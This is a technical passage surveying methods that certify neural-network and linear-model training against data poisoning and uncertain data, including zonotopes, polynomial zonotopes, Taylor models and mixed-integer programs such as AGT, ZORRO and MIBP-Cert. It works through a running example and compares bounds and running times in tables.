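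In the earlier linear model, where each of 100 samples affects a different weight, an attacker who changes one label can move the averaged gradient only along one of 100 axes that meet at a point. The smallest convex set containing these changes has triangular faces. Every face of a zonotope is symmetric about its own centre, so no zonotope has this shape, and any zonotope that encloses the changes must also contain impossible ones.

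A workable compromise is to handle the effects of the weights and the poisoning separately. At given weights, an altered sample's gradient equals its clean gradient plus the change caused by the alteration. We can average the clean gradients as affine forms, which keeps their linear dependence on the weights. For each parameter, we then bound the change for every sample, combine the n smallest lower bounds and the n largest upper bounds as in the interval rule, and cover the resulting interval with one new noise symbol. This is sound because the bound on each change holds for all weights in the box.

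In the running example, if the weights are the same before and after poisoning, poisoning A changes the gradient for w2 by between −0.056 and 0.085, and poisoning B changes it by between −0.201 and 0.108. B's interval contains A's, so B determines both ends. The table shows the new weights for the full batch, using changes found by calculus. Computed bounds on the changes would give somewhat wider results.

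| Bounded poisoning, n = 1 | New w1 | New w2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [0.9106, 1.1476] | [0.4265, 0.6872] |
| Affine clean gradients plus bounded changes | [0.9244, 1.1319] | [0.4564, 0.6575] |
| Exact range | [0.9256, 1.1294] | [0.4576, 0.6539] |

Most of the looseness disappears even though the attacker's choice of sample is still represented by plain intervals, because the clean gradients cause most of the widening in this example. The hidden unit is on for both clean samples, so the undecided switch affects only B's change. The result still allows a different worst sample for each weight.

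### Gradient descent on zonotopes for linear models

Zhu and colleagues study uncertain data in general, such as missing values and measurement errors, and not only attacks. Their system, ZORRO, assumes that the uncertain cells of the training table are known and gives each of them a symbol. A missing value that must lie in [0, 10], for instance, becomes 5 + 5e. (The general formula in their appendix uses the lower end of the range as the centre. For this example it would give 0 + 5e, or [−5, 5], which leaves out half of the possible values.)

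Ridge regression adds λ times the squared length of the weight vector to the mean squared error. It has a closed-form solution, but simulating gradient descent is still useful because the solution requires inverting a matrix that contains symbols. Even for a toy dataset with ten samples and three uncertain cells, Zhu and colleagues get ratios of quadratic polynomials in three symbols, and the extreme values of these ratios are hard to compute.

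Their gradient step multiplies everything out, replaces each product of symbols with a fresh symbol, subtracts the result from the weights and merges symbols. It also replaces squares of symbols with a symbol ranging over [−1, 1]. In the running example, this rule gives [−1.252, −0.748] for the gradient for w2, slightly wider than the range above. Each step is sound, but repeated steps may not converge. In one of their examples, the zonotope keeps growing even though a bounded zonotope containing every optimal model exists.

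They therefore look directly for a fixed point, a set of weights that the step maps to itself. Gradient descent on the ridge loss with a suitable learning rate reaches the optimum from any starting point, so if a set of weights, paired with the datasets it belongs to, maps to itself, it must contain the optimum for every possible dataset. Unlike an AGT bound, the fixed point covers training to convergence from any initialisation, but only because the loss has a single optimum.

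To find the fixed point, Zhu and colleagues split the weights into a centre, a part that is linear in the data symbols, and a remainder with symbols of its own. The centre is the ordinary ridge solution for the central data. The linear part follows from a system of linear equations. The remainder is a box in rotated coordinates, with a vector of radii k that satisfies

k = c0 + C·k

Here c0 comes from products of data symbols alone, and C·k describes how the existing remainder carries over to the next step.

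For example, suppose a model with one weight, ŷ = θ·x, is trained with λ = 0 on a single sample with y = 1 and x = 1 + 0.1e1. The optimal weight for each x is 1/x, so its exact range is [0.909, 1.111]. The affine enclosure has centre 1 and linear part −0.1e1. After dividing out the learning rate, the condition on the remainder becomes k = 0.011 + 0.21k, so k is about 0.0139. The enclosure is therefore 1 − 0.1e1 + 0.0139f, or [0.886, 1.114]. By contrast, repeated interval updates never converge here, by the width identity.

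The equation has no useful solution when the data are too uncertain. If x = 1 + r·e1, the factor 0.21 becomes 2r + r², which reaches 1 at r = 0.414. Beyond that the method finds no fixed point for λ = 0, even though 1/x remains bounded for all r below 1. More regularisation helps, and Zhu and colleagues prove that a fixed point exists if λ is at least some number β that depends on the data. The condition should be λ > β, because in this example λ = β gives 0·k = c0 with positive c0, which has no solution.

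If β is too large, one can split the range of the data, solve for each part and enclose all the results in one set. For r = 0.5, splitting the range of x into [0.5, 1] and [1, 1.5] is enough. This takes much more computation when many cells are uncertain, since halving the range of each of 20 cells gives more than a million parts. Zhu and colleagues report that β was 0 for most of the real datasets they examined.

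They tested ZORRO on predicting fuel consumption for 392 cars and medical insurance charges for 1,338 people. They counted a prediction as robust if its range was narrower than 5% of the label range for the cars and 0.8% for the insurance data. With uncertain labels, ZORRO consistently certified more predictions than an earlier interval method by Meyer and colleagues. At higher levels of uncertainty, the interval method failed to certify most of the test data, while ZORRO still certified all of it.

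This comparison isolates dependency loss unusually well. The ridge solution is linear in the labels, so if only the labels are uncertain, c0 is 0 and the zonotope is exact. If the interval method fails to certify something that the zonotope certifies, the cause is therefore the looseness of the intervals.

ZORRO certified fewer predictions when the weight of the cars was uncertain than when the labels were uncertain by a similar amount, partly because features enter the gradient through products. When the uncertainty was small, its range for the test loss was close to the range found by enumerating possible datasets, but the gap grew with the uncertainty. Stronger regularisation made more predictions robust because it pulls all possible models towards zero, but the worst-case loss was usually lowest for a small positive λ, such as 0.02.

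### Zonotopes over the weights of a network

Zhu and colleagues say that other kinds of models would need their own zonotope methods and that the symbolic computation is difficult. A ReLU network introduces products of weights from different layers, and ReLUs whose on/off state may be undecided. Its loss can also have many optima, so the fixed-point argument no longer applies and one would have to follow the training steps one by one. Sosnin and colleagues do not list zonotopes among the parameter domains for AGT.

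*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) uses zonotopes over network weights for a different purpose. Its method starts from a trained network and a requirement, such as a minimum accuracy on an earlier task, and searches for the largest box or zonotope around the current weights in which every network meets the requirement. The search alternates between enlarging the region and penalising violations of the certified bound. Projecting updated weights back into the region ensures that the network still meets the requirement, whatever data or training algorithm produced the update.

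For poisoning, this reverses the order of calculation in AGT. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first fix the set of allowed weights, so they don't need to assume any limit on the attacker. Even replacement poisoning without clipping could not break the requirement. But the projection changes the training procedure. The guarantee also covers only the earlier requirement, so poisoned data can still ruin what the network learns from the update. If the requirement concerns a distribution of inputs rather than a fixed set of samples, the guarantee holds only with high probability.

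## Polynomial domains that keep products of uncertain quantities

A polynomial can keep products of symbols, which an affine form replaces with a new symbol. Polynomials suit gradient descent because each gradient is a polynomial in the weights and the data when the loss is squared error and it is known whether each ReLU is on or off.

In a network with K layers and fixed ReLU states, the output is a sum of products that contain at most one weight from each layer. It therefore has degree K in the weights, and so does the loss derivative 2(ŷ − y). To get the gradient for one weight, backpropagation multiplies this derivative by weights from the other K − 1 layers, which gives degree 2K − 1. The running example has K = 2, and its gradient for w2 is

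2·w1²·w2·x² − 2·w1·x·y

This has degree 3 in the weights and degree 2 in the input.

### The exact gradients for sample A

For the clean sample A, x and y are both 1. Substituting w1 = 1 + 0.1e1 and w2 = 0.5 + 0.1e2 and multiplying out gives

gradient for w2 = −1 + 0.2e2 + 0.04e1·e2 + 0.01e1² + 0.002e1²·e2

gradient for w1 = −0.5 + 0.05e1 + 0.02e1·e2 + 0.02e2² + 0.002e1·e2²

These formulas are exact, since every choice of e1 and e2 gives the gradients at the corresponding weights. They also preserve the relationship that boxes lose, in which each weight times its gradient gives the same product. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update gives

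new w1 = 1.05 + 0.095e1 − 0.002e1·e2 − 0.002e2² − 0.0002e1·e2²

new w2 = 0.6 + 0.08e2 − 0.004e1·e2 − 0.001e1² − 0.0002e1²·e2

If the attacker can alter A's input, x becomes 1 + 0.1e6 and the gradient for w2 has 16 terms instead of 5.

### Polynomial zonotopes and Taylor models

Althoff introduced polynomial zonotopes in 2013 to enclose the states that a nonlinear dynamical system can reach. Kochdumper and Althoff (2019), in *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes*, gave them a more compact form with two kinds of symbols, all ranging over −1 to 1. Dependent symbols can appear in powers and products, and several terms can share them. An independent symbol appears in only one term, to the first power. In their two-dimensional example, the coordinates are

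4 + 2a1 + a2 + 2a1³·a2 + b1 and 4 + 2a2 + 2a1³·a2

where a1 and a2 are dependent and b1 is independent. The terms with dependent symbols can give the set a curved, non-convex shape. Calculations with them are exact but expensive, while calculations with independent symbols are faster and often approximate.

Althoff's original form reserved space for every possible product up to a chosen degree, while Kochdumper and Althoff store only the products that occur. Their example is a single product of 20 symbols, one of them raised to the tenth power. The new form stores it as one term, and they count 30,045,015 terms for the old form. That count is for total degree 10, but the product has total degree 29, so the old form would need about 28 trillion terms.

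A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that contains the error. If we keep terms up to degree 2, the gradient for w2 on sample A becomes

−1 + 0.2e2 + 0.04e1·e2 + 0.01e1² + [−0.002, 0.002]

A Taylor model's error interval has no symbol, so later operations treat each copy of it as independent. Repeated updates can therefore widen it just as they widen a parameter box. If an independent symbol represents the same error, the weight and its gradient share that symbol, and the error can partly cancel. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) gives the rapid growth of the error interval as one reason why Taylor models were less precise in its experiments.

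### An exact polynomial still needs a range

A parameter box or a check on a ReLU needs the smallest and largest values of a polynomial, and these are not obvious from its coefficients. The simplest method bounds each term separately. A term in which every exponent is even, such as e1², lies between 0 and its coefficient, and any other term can have either sign. For the gradient for w2 on the clean A, this gives

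lower end: −1 − 0.2 − 0.04 + 0 − 0.002 = −1.242

upper end: −1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.002 = −0.748

The upper end is exact, but the true minimum is −1.232. The lower end combines e1² = 0 with e1·e2 = −1, which would require e1 to be both 0 and ±1. The interval is the same as the affine one, so the exact polynomial has not yet improved the bound. For the poisoned A, bounding term by term gives [−1.317, −0.663], while the exact range is [−1.249, −0.663].

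After a second step on the clean A, the weights are polynomials of degree 9, but a term-by-term bound on w2 is still hardly better than the affine one.

| w2 after two steps on A | Range | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [0.4850, 0.8755] | 0.391 |
| Affine forms | [0.6015, 0.7532] | 0.152 |
| Exact polynomial, bounded term by term | [0.6020, 0.7517] | 0.150 |
| Exact range | [0.6122, 0.7492] | 0.137 |

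Finding the exact range of a polynomial over a box is NP-hard even for quadratic polynomials. Kochdumper and colleagues consider exact bounds infeasible inside a network, where every neuron needs them, and use the term-by-term method instead.

Checking whether the polynomial always increases or always decreases in one of its symbols can tighten the bounds with little computation. The gradient for w2 has derivative 0.2 + 0.04e1 + 0.002e1² with respect to e2. This is positive over the whole range of e1, so the minimum is at e2 = −1 and the maximum is at e2 = 1. Substituting each value leaves a quadratic in e1 whose extreme values are easy to find, so the resulting range is exact. The same check gives the exact range of w2 after two steps.

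Bernstein bounds, one of the options that Kochdumper and Althoff list, work even when no symbol passes this check. They rewrite the polynomial as a combination of basis functions that are never negative and always add up to 1. For a quadratic in one symbol e, these functions are

(1 − e)²/4, (1 − e²)/2 and (1 + e)²/4

The value of the polynomial is then a weighted average of its coefficients in this basis, so it lies between the smallest and the largest. The gradient for w2 has three coefficients for each end of e2:

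e2 = −1: −1.152, −1.208, −1.232

e2 = 1: −0.828, −0.812, −0.748

The smallest and largest Bernstein coefficients are both at corners of the box, where a coefficient equals the polynomial's value, so the Bernstein range [−1.232, −0.748] is exact.

The Bernstein range of the gradient for w1 is [−0.568, −0.408], while the true minimum is about −0.556. Splitting the range of e2 in half and computing coefficients for each half raises the lower bound to −0.560. Splitting each half again raises it to −0.556, which matches the true minimum to three decimals.

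The computation for both remedies grows exponentially with the number of symbols. A full table of Bernstein coefficients at least doubles in size with each added symbol, so 100 symbols need at least 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, coefficients. Splitting every symbol's range in half also produces 2¹⁰⁰ boxes. In a large model, one could split only the ranges of the few symbols that contribute most to the width.

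### How quickly the polynomials grow

After one step, the weights are polynomials of degree up to 2K − 1. The next step substitutes these polynomials into another gradient of degree 2K − 1, so the degrees multiply. After T steps, the degree can be

(2K − 1)^T

For a four-layer network, the degree is 16,807 after five steps. If the data are uncertain too, the two factors of x raise it further.

A polynomial of degree d in p symbols can have up to C(d + p, p) terms. The table gives this limit for a two-layer network in which each starting weight has its own symbol.

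| Steps | Highest degree | Terms with 2 symbols | Terms with 100 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 176,851 |
| 2 | 9 | 55 | 4.3 trillion |
| 3 | 27 | 406 | more than 10²⁷ |

Many of these terms may be missing. For example, the gradient for w2 on the clean A has 5 of the 10 possible terms. But even with two symbols, the upper bound after ten steps is about 1.7 billion terms for each weight. Exact constraint programs avoid this expansion by giving each product its own variable and passing the equations to a solver.

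Linear regression is the mildest case because K = 1 and the gradient is linear in the weights. Even if the starting weights are known, uncertain features raise the degree by 2 at every step. Zhu and colleagues state that the size of the polynomials grows exponentially with the number of steps. Merging identical products slows this growth when the number of uncertain values is fixed. With p uncertain values, there are at most C(2T + p, p) terms after T steps. For ten steps, this bound is 1,771 terms with three uncertain values but exceeds 10²² with 100, so merging alone does not make the method practical for large problems.

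### Cutting the degree and the number of terms

To keep the polynomials manageable, we can replace some terms with a sound bound on their values. Cutting the weights after the step on A back to degree 2 gives

new w1 = 1.05 + 0.095e1 − 0.002e1·e2 − 0.002e2² + 0.0002f1

new w2 = 0.6 + 0.08e2 − 0.004e1·e2 − 0.001e1² + 0.0002f2

where f1 and f2 are fresh independent symbols. This adds very little width, because the cubic terms are products of three small deviations. In a deep network, we should cut the degree after each multiplication, since waiting until the end of the step would allow the intermediate polynomials to become too large.

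Even with the degree limited to 2, a polynomial in 100 symbols can have 5,151 terms, so Kochdumper and Althoff also remove the terms with the smallest coefficient vectors, whatever their degree. They enclose the removed terms together in a box and add that box to the remaining polynomial.

After many reductions, independent symbols may account for most of the set's size. The next multiplication would then approximate most of the products. Kochdumper and Althoff periodically enclose the independent part in a box and give each side of the box a new dependent symbol. This does not recover the lost relationships, but later products can track the new symbols.

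If the number of terms stays proportional to the dimension n, a general quadratic map takes on the order of n³ operations per output. For 10,000 weights and as many outputs, this is about 10¹⁶ operations. Backpropagation should take fewer because it has more structure than a general quadratic map, but a box would still take far fewer operations than either.

### Undecided ReLUs and softmax

A ReLU that is certainly on or off leaves the polynomial exact. If its input ranges over [l, u] with l < 0 < u, Kochdumper and colleagues fit a quadratic and add an interval for the error. One of their formulas simplifies to

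u · ((ẑ − l)/(u − l))²

For the poisoned B, with ẑ in [−0.055, 0.165], the quadratic's error lies in [−0.0103, 0.0183]. This interval is 0.029 wide, compared with 0.041 for the band between parallel lines. When l = −u, the quadratic's error interval is half as wide as the band. But when l = −0.1 and u = 1, the error interval is 0.211 wide and the band only 0.091. Kochdumper and colleagues warn that this formula for the quadratic is less accurate when one end is much farther from zero than the other. They suggest trying several fits and keeping the one with the smallest error.

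Higher degrees do not help with the derivative of an undecided ReLU, because no polynomial can match its jump. The derivative again becomes 0.5 + 0.5f, with a new symbol f. But polynomials can keep f in products, so all gradients that pass through the unit use the same on/off value.

One can also treat the on and off states of each undecided unit separately and use an exact polynomial for each. With v undecided units, this gives up to 2^v combinations, and the same unit can be on for one training sample and off for another.

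Softmax and the sigmoid are not polynomials, so they need a fit and an error bound even when every ReLU is certain. The fit can be very close over a narrow range. If the poisoned A's output is a logit in [0.324, 0.726], a second-order Taylor polynomial around the midpoint matches the sigmoid to within 0.00016, compared with 0.0027 for the straight band. But over [−5, 5], the second-order polynomial is the line 0.5 + ŷ/4, which reaches 1.75 at the upper end, where the sigmoid is 0.993, so the constant bounds 0 and 1 are better there.

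### Representing the attacker's choice of sample

Polynomials can also describe an attacker who must choose one sample. In the running example, let c_A be the change in the gradients from poisoning A and c_B the change from poisoning B. A selector symbol s combines them:

((1 + s)/2)·c_A + ((1 − s)/2)·c_B

The value s = 1 selects A, and s = −1 selects B. Values in between give mixtures that no attacker can produce, but every weight now uses the same mixture. With the earlier interval bounds, the two averaged gradients sum to at most −0.3834, which is the correct limit for those bounds with a single poisoned sample. The box allowed a sum as high as −0.3715.

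Affine forms cannot keep the products of s with the symbols in c_A and c_B. Kochdumper and Althoff prove that polynomial zonotopes can represent every bounded polytope exactly, including those with triangular faces, which ordinary zonotopes cannot represent. Their method for combining two sets doubles the number of terms in each. Combining 100 samples in pairs takes seven rounds, so the number of terms for each sample can grow by a factor of 128. If an attacker can alter n samples, adding n independent copies of the combined set is sound, although it lets the attacker select the same sample more than once.

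### Evidence from verification and linear regression

Kochdumper and colleagues tested polynomial zonotopes on trained networks with known weights. One benchmark, ACAS Xu, contains aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. They used quadratic fits in the first two layers and linear fits in the rest, and split the set of inputs where necessary. On five selected problems, the method took between 0.16 and 0.43 seconds, and it was the fastest of 14 tools on one of them.

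It did better on dynamical systems controlled by neural networks, where it was significantly faster than the other tools on all but two benchmarks. On one benchmark with a sigmoid controller, it took 1 second, while the others took between 83 and 13,402 seconds. On another, it failed to verify a property that a competing tool verified in 3 seconds.

Training resembles this second application because each step maps the current weights to new ones. Sosnin and colleagues describe training as a nonlinear dynamical system and relate their work to reachability analysis, the field for which Althoff developed polynomial zonotopes. They compute their bounds with intervals, linear programs and mixed-integer programs.

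For linear models, Zhu and colleagues prove that one gradient step with squared error is exact on polynomial zonotopes, although their practical method uses ordinary zonotopes. No published method appears to use polynomial zonotopes or Taylor models to certify the training of a neural network, so they remain untested candidates for this purpose.

The number of symbols is the main obstacle. Kochdumper and colleagues tested controlled systems with 2 to 12 state variables. A network with 11 inputs, one hidden layer of 64 units and one output has 833 parameters, and a cubic polynomial in 833 symbols has up to 97 million terms.

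## Exact constraints and their relaxations for one update

One can give every intermediate quantity its own variable and connect the variables by equations and inequalities, instead of multiplying out each gradient. A solver, such as the commercial program Gurobi, then searches for the smallest or largest new weight that satisfies all of these constraints. This problem is a mixed-integer program because some variables can only be 0 or 1, and it is bilinear because some constraints multiply two variables.

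### The step as a list of constraints

In the running example, w1 and w2 range over the parameter box. A binary variable for each sample records whether the attacker alters it:

1 − 0.1·s_A ≤ x_A ≤ 1 + 0.1·s_A

0.05 − 0.1·s_B ≤ x_B ≤ 0.05 + 0.1·s_B

s_A + s_B ≤ 1

If s_A is 0, x_A must equal 1. The last line limits the attacker to one sample. For each sample, the remaining constraints follow the training step:

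u = w1·x

h = ReLU(u), where a = 1 if the unit is on and a = 0 if it is off

ŷ = w2·h

g = 2(ŷ − 1)

gradient for w2 = g·h

gradient for w1 = g·w2·a·x

The update subtracts 0.05 times the sum of the two samples' gradients from each weight. Solvers multiply only two variables at a time, so the gradient for w1 needs helper variables for its partial products.

The other threat models need only small changes, which Sosnin and colleagues write out in their longer account of AGT. For removal, each gradient is multiplied by 1 − s. The batch size then varies, but multiplying both sides of the update by it removes the division and leaves only products. For replacement, each new sample gets its own variables and its own forward and backward pass, and its features must lie in a bounded region.

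### The ReLU constraints

Suppose u lies in [L, U] with L < 0 < U. The constraints must force z = u when a = 1 and z = 0 when a = 0. The ReLU is never below u or 0, so two inequalities hold in both states:

z ≥ u and z ≥ 0

The upper limit on z must be u when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. Two more inequalities achieve this:

z ≤ U·a and z ≤ u − L·(1 − a)

If a = 1, the last inequality becomes z ≤ u, so z = u, and z ≥ 0 then gives u ≥ 0. If a = 0, the third inequality gives z = 0, and z ≥ u then gives u ≤ 0. The remaining inequality has no effect in either case, because L and U bound u. This is the big-M formulation, named after the large constant M that often replaces U and −L. For the poisoned B, L is −0.055 and U is 0.165.

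The preprint of the longer AGT account gives the last inequality as z ≤ u − M·a, but it should be z ≤ u + M·(1 − a). The printed constraints have no solution unless u = 0. With a = 1, z would have to be at least u and at most u − M, which is impossible. With a = 0, z would have to equal both u and 0. Sosnin and colleagues use the correct form in their later paper on exact certification.

The derivative of the ReLU is a, so the backward pass needs no new binary variables. At u = 0 the constraints allow both values of a, so they cover either convention for the derivative there.

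### Which losses fit exactly

Squared error can be encoded exactly because its derivative is linear in the output and the label. The hinge loss is ReLU(1 − y·ŷ), so the same four inequalities describe it. Its derivative is −y·h, where h is the binary variable in those inequalities. For labels 0 and 1, which the later paper uses, the derivative is −(2y − 1)·h. The paper prints −2y·h instead, which would make the gradient zero for every sample with label 0.

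Cross-entropy has no exact encoding of this kind, and Sosnin and colleagues leave relaxations of it to future work. Lorenz and colleagues suggest enclosing other losses and activations between straight segments. For example, the sigmoid lies between 0.25x + 0.48 and 0.25x + 0.5 on [0, 1]. Using more segments can make the enclosure as tight as desired but adds binary variables.

### What the shared variables rule out

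Interval arithmetic gave the poisoned B a gradient for w1 of up to 0.06 because it combined an input of −0.05 with a switch of 1. In the program, the switch a can be 1 only if u = w1·x is at least 0, which is impossible for a negative x because w1 is positive. The program therefore gives a largest gradient of 0, which is exact.

The interval rule also poisoned B to get the upper end for w1 and A to get the upper end for w2. Combining these two ends would require s_A = s_B = 1, which the budget forbids. All gradients use the same s_A, s_B, w1 and w2, so the averaged gradients have much narrower ranges:

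| Averaged gradient | Interval rule | Exact program |
|---|---|---|
| w1 | [−0.4756, −0.1060] | [−0.3587, −0.2040] |
| w2 | [−0.8720, −0.2655] | [−0.7701, −0.3740] |
| Largest sum of the two | −0.3715 | −0.5780 |

In the exact program, B is the worst sample at all four ends. The interval rule gave A for three of them only because its gradient bounds were loose.

### Boxes and polytopes

Minimising and maximising each new weight takes two solves per weight and gives a box. In the running example, the box matches the exact ranges from before, [0.9256, 1.1294] for w1 and [0.4576, 0.6539] for w2. The old weight and its gradient are in the same program, so a weight's range can narrow, as it does slightly for w2.

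The box still combines extremes that may not occur together. Minimising and maximising other weighted sums of the weights can exclude some of these combinations. Each solve adds a flat face to the enclosure, which becomes a polytope. Here the box allows the difference between the new w1 and the new w2 to lie anywhere in [0.2717, 0.6718]. Minimising and maximising that difference directly narrows the interval to [0.2821, 0.6608], so these two solves cut off two corners of the box.

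The gain is much larger in the earlier linear model, where each of 100 samples affects a different weight. If the attacker changes one label by ν, even an exact box allows the sum of the averaged gradients to change by 2ν, while maximising the sum directly gives the true limit, 2ν/100. Describing the whole set would take 2¹⁰⁰ faces, one for each combination of signs, so one has to choose directions that matter for the later certificate.

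The solver often runs out of time on large programs. While it searches, it keeps the best solution found so far and a proven limit, called the dual bound, which no solution can pass. Sosnin and colleagues note that every feasible solution is an actual attack and every dual bound is a sound certificate. The parameter box must use the dual bound because, if the solver stops early, the best solution found may lie inside the true range.

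### Replacing products with straight lines

The bilinear products are hard for a solver because the constraints containing them are not convex. Suppose a lies in [a_L, a_U], b lies in [b_L, b_U] and c = a·b. The factors a − a_L and b − b_L are never negative, so neither is their product. Multiplying it out gives

c ≥ a_L·b + b_L·a − a_L·b_L

The other pairs of endpoints give three similar inequalities, and together they form the McCormick envelope. For c = w1·w2 in the running example, the envelope is

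c ≥ 0.9·w2 + 0.4·w1 − 0.36

c ≥ 1.1·w2 + 0.6·w1 − 0.66

c ≤ 0.9·w2 + 0.6·w1 − 0.54

c ≤ 1.1·w2 + 0.4·w1 − 0.44

At the midpoint of the box, where the product is 0.5, the envelope allows any c in [0.49, 0.51]. The error is largest there and equals the product of the two radii. It is zero when either factor is at an end of its range, so the envelope gives the exact range [0.36, 0.66], while the affine form gave [0.34, 0.66]. The envelope is also exact for any product with a binary variable, since a binary variable is always at an end of its range.

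For a step on the clean sample A alone, replacing every product with linear constraints gives a linear program, which solvers handle quickly. The table shows the result when the range of the loss derivative is computed with interval arithmetic.

| Step on A alone | New w1 | New w2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [0.9272, 1.1768] | [0.4612, 0.7408] |
| Affine forms | [0.9508, 1.1472] | [0.5148, 0.6842] |
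| Linear program | [0.9512, 1.1482] | [0.5152, 0.6839] |
| Exact range | [0.9512, 1.1455] | [0.5152, 0.6828] |

The linear program is about as tight as the affine forms, because it also keeps the link between a weight and its gradient.

### Relaxing the binary variables

The other simplification lets each binary variable take any value from 0 to 1. For an undecided ReLU, eliminating a from the four inequalities leaves z ≥ 0, z ≥ u and the upper line that CROWN uses. For the choice of samples, the attacker can alter both A and B by up to 0.05 each. Sosnin and colleagues describe the relaxed attacker as able to partly poison more than n samples within the same total.

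A fractional switch also restores part of the spurious gradient for the poisoned B. If x is about −0.031 and w1 is 0.9, the switch can be 0.5, and the gradient for w1 can reach 0.018. With the looser constants L = −1 and U = 1, the gradient can reach 0.057, nearly the 0.06 from interval arithmetic. The exact program gives 0 with either pair of constants, but the tightness of a relaxation depends heavily on the bounds for the intermediate values.

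Interval arithmetic gives these bounds with little computation. Minimising and maximising the intermediate quantities in separate optimisation problems can tighten them. Sosnin and colleagues found that this lowered the dual bound faster when they certified a linear classifier of iris flowers. For replacement attacks, they also used separate variables for the original and injected samples, so that only the injected samples needed loose constants.

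The two simplifications can be used separately or together. The table gives the order of magnitude of each program's size for K layers of m neurons, batches of b samples, T steps and a dataset of N samples with d features.

| Program | Binary variables | Continuous variables | Constraints with products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | m·K·b·T + N | m²·K·T + m·K·b·T + N·d | m²·K·T + m·K·b·T |
| Products relaxed | m·K·b·T + N | m²·K·b·T + N·d | 0 |
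| Binaries relaxed | 0 | m²·K·T + m·K·b·T + N·d | m²·K·T + m·K·b·T |
| Both relaxed (linear program) | 0 | m²·K·b·T + N·d | 0 |

Removing the products makes the program larger because each product of a weight and a hidden value needs its own variable for every sample. One step on four layers of 64 neurons with a batch of 100 involves about 16,000 weights but 1.6 million such products.

### Splitting the problem

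When T is greater than 1, the program covers several steps at once and gives each sample one binary variable and one set of altered features for all of them. A budget of n therefore applies to the whole dataset rather than to each batch, and a sample keeps the same alteration in every epoch. Solving for one step at a time loses both advantages.

As a compromise, Sosnin and colleagues propose solving for a window of several steps, enclosing the resulting weights in a box and starting the next window from that box. The box doesn't preserve the relationships among the weights. It also doesn't record which samples the attacker has already altered, so every window has to allow for n newly altered samples.

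One can also bound each sample's gradient in a separate program. This requires at least two programs per weight and sample, but they are small and can run in parallel. Sosnin and colleagues did not test this split. In the running example, it removes the spurious 0.06 because both uses of the ReLU are in the same program. However, it allows each sample to have its own worst-case weights, and the results have to pass through the interval rules for averaging and updating.

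| Bounded poisoning, n = 1 | New w1 | New w2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [0.9106, 1.1476] | [0.4265, 0.6872] |
| Exact program for each sample | [0.9200, 1.1361] | [0.4374, 0.6770] |
| Exact program for the step | [0.9256, 1.1294] | [0.4576, 0.6539] |

For w2, solving for each sample separately removes only about a third of the excess width. Most of the remaining excess comes from subtracting the gradient outside the program. By the width identity, this subtraction can never narrow the range.

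### MIBP-Cert

Lorenz and colleagues formulate each step as an exact program and pass a box to the next step. A network with m parameters needs 2m solves per step, all with the same constraints but different objectives. To certify a prediction, they minimise the difference between one class's logit and each of the others over the final box. If no class is certain to have the largest logit, the model abstains.

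The threat model can be any set of constraints the solver accepts. Besides bounding each feature's shift by ε, it can limit how many entries change, allow changes in only one direction, or protect the samples of one class. The printed gradient for a bias contains a misprint, an extra factor of the layer's own output, which has to be removed in implementations.

Most of the experiments used networks with two layers of 20 neurons each, trained with the hinge loss on batches of 100. The attacker could shift the features of every training sample by up to ε. The table compares certified accuracy with that of FullCert, which uses intervals.

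| Dataset | ε | MIBP-Cert | FullCert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two half-moons | 0.0001 | 83.3% | 83.9% |
| | 0.001 | 82.0% | 82.2% |
| | 0.01 | 81.4% | 71.5% |
| Iris, two classes | 0.1 | 100% | 88% |
| | 0.2 | 92% | 76% |
| | 0.3 | 40% | 20% |
| Iris, three classes | 0.01 | 72% | 68% |
| | 0.02 | 68% | 64% |
| Breast cancer | 0.001 | 94% | 83% |
| | 0.01 | 51% | 38% |

On the half-moons at ε = 0.01, AGT with intervals and CROWN reached 69.0%. Exact steps make little difference for small ε, where the intervals are still narrow, but a larger one for larger ε. Each iris test set has only 25 flowers, so each 4-point difference with three classes is a single flower.

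Lorenz and colleagues also report that MIBP-Cert varies much less than FullCert between random seeds on the half-moons, with standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.06 against 3.6 to 11.2. These numbers seem to be in different units. With 200 test points, the accuracy of a single run is a multiple of 0.5%, so runs averaging 83.3% must have a standard deviation of at least 0.2 percentage points. If 0.05 is a fraction, it means 5 percentage points, and MIBP-Cert varied less than FullCert only at ε = 0.01.

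More flexible constraints can represent missing categorical data. For example, one model uses a survey of 714 adults over 50 to predict how often a person visits a doctor from 14 categorical answers. A set of binary variables, exactly one of which is 1, represents each missing answer, so it can stand for any valid reply.

| Assumption about the training data | Predictions that cannot change | Certified accuracy |
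|---|---|---|
| All answers correct | 100% | 56.3% |
| Missing mental-health answers could be anything | 98.6% | 56.3% |
| Any missing answer could be anything | 95.8% | 53.5% |
| Mental health possibly overstated by one level | 91.5% | 50.7% |

The main drawback is the running time. On the half-moons with ε = 0.0001, an epoch took 19 seconds, compared with 0.01 seconds for FullCert and 0.04 for AGT. In a test of network size at ε = 0.01, increasing the number of parameters from 27 to 152, less than a sixfold increase, made an epoch take 37 times as long, up from 0.75 seconds to 27.7. The running time also depends on the number of undecided ReLUs. In the first two steps with batches of 100, the solver explored 116 branches at ε = 0.01 and 174,552 at ε = 0.1.

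Lorenz and colleagues argue that exact steps prevent the divergence seen with intervals, because under a convex loss each run moves towards its optimum. They saw no divergence in their experiments, which typically ran for 5 to 10 epochs on the half-moons dataset. But the box around all the runs can still grow without bound. In the earlier example of a convex quadratic loss in three weights, it grew by 6% per step although every step was exact.

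### How much tighter the solver's bounds are

Sosnin and colleagues compared intervals with all four programs on 128 half-moon points. They trained a linear classifier with 10 parameters on cubic features, using the hinge loss, batches of 64 and a learning rate of 5. Training ran for seven epochs, or 14 steps. The attacker could flip one label. Gurobi ran on 16 threads for up to an hour per problem. The table gives the total width of the final parameter intervals, with the running time in seconds in brackets.

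| Steps per window | Both relaxed (linear program) | Binaries relaxed | Products relaxed | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 311.3 (66) | 296.4 (4,418) | 207.5 (355) | 198.5 (290) |
| 3 | 275.4 (60) | 244.8 (28,954) | 78.2 (37,849) | 79.0 (54,192) |
| 5 | 243.7 (86) | 233.5 (30,689) | 55.8 (58,724) | 52.2 (54,634) |
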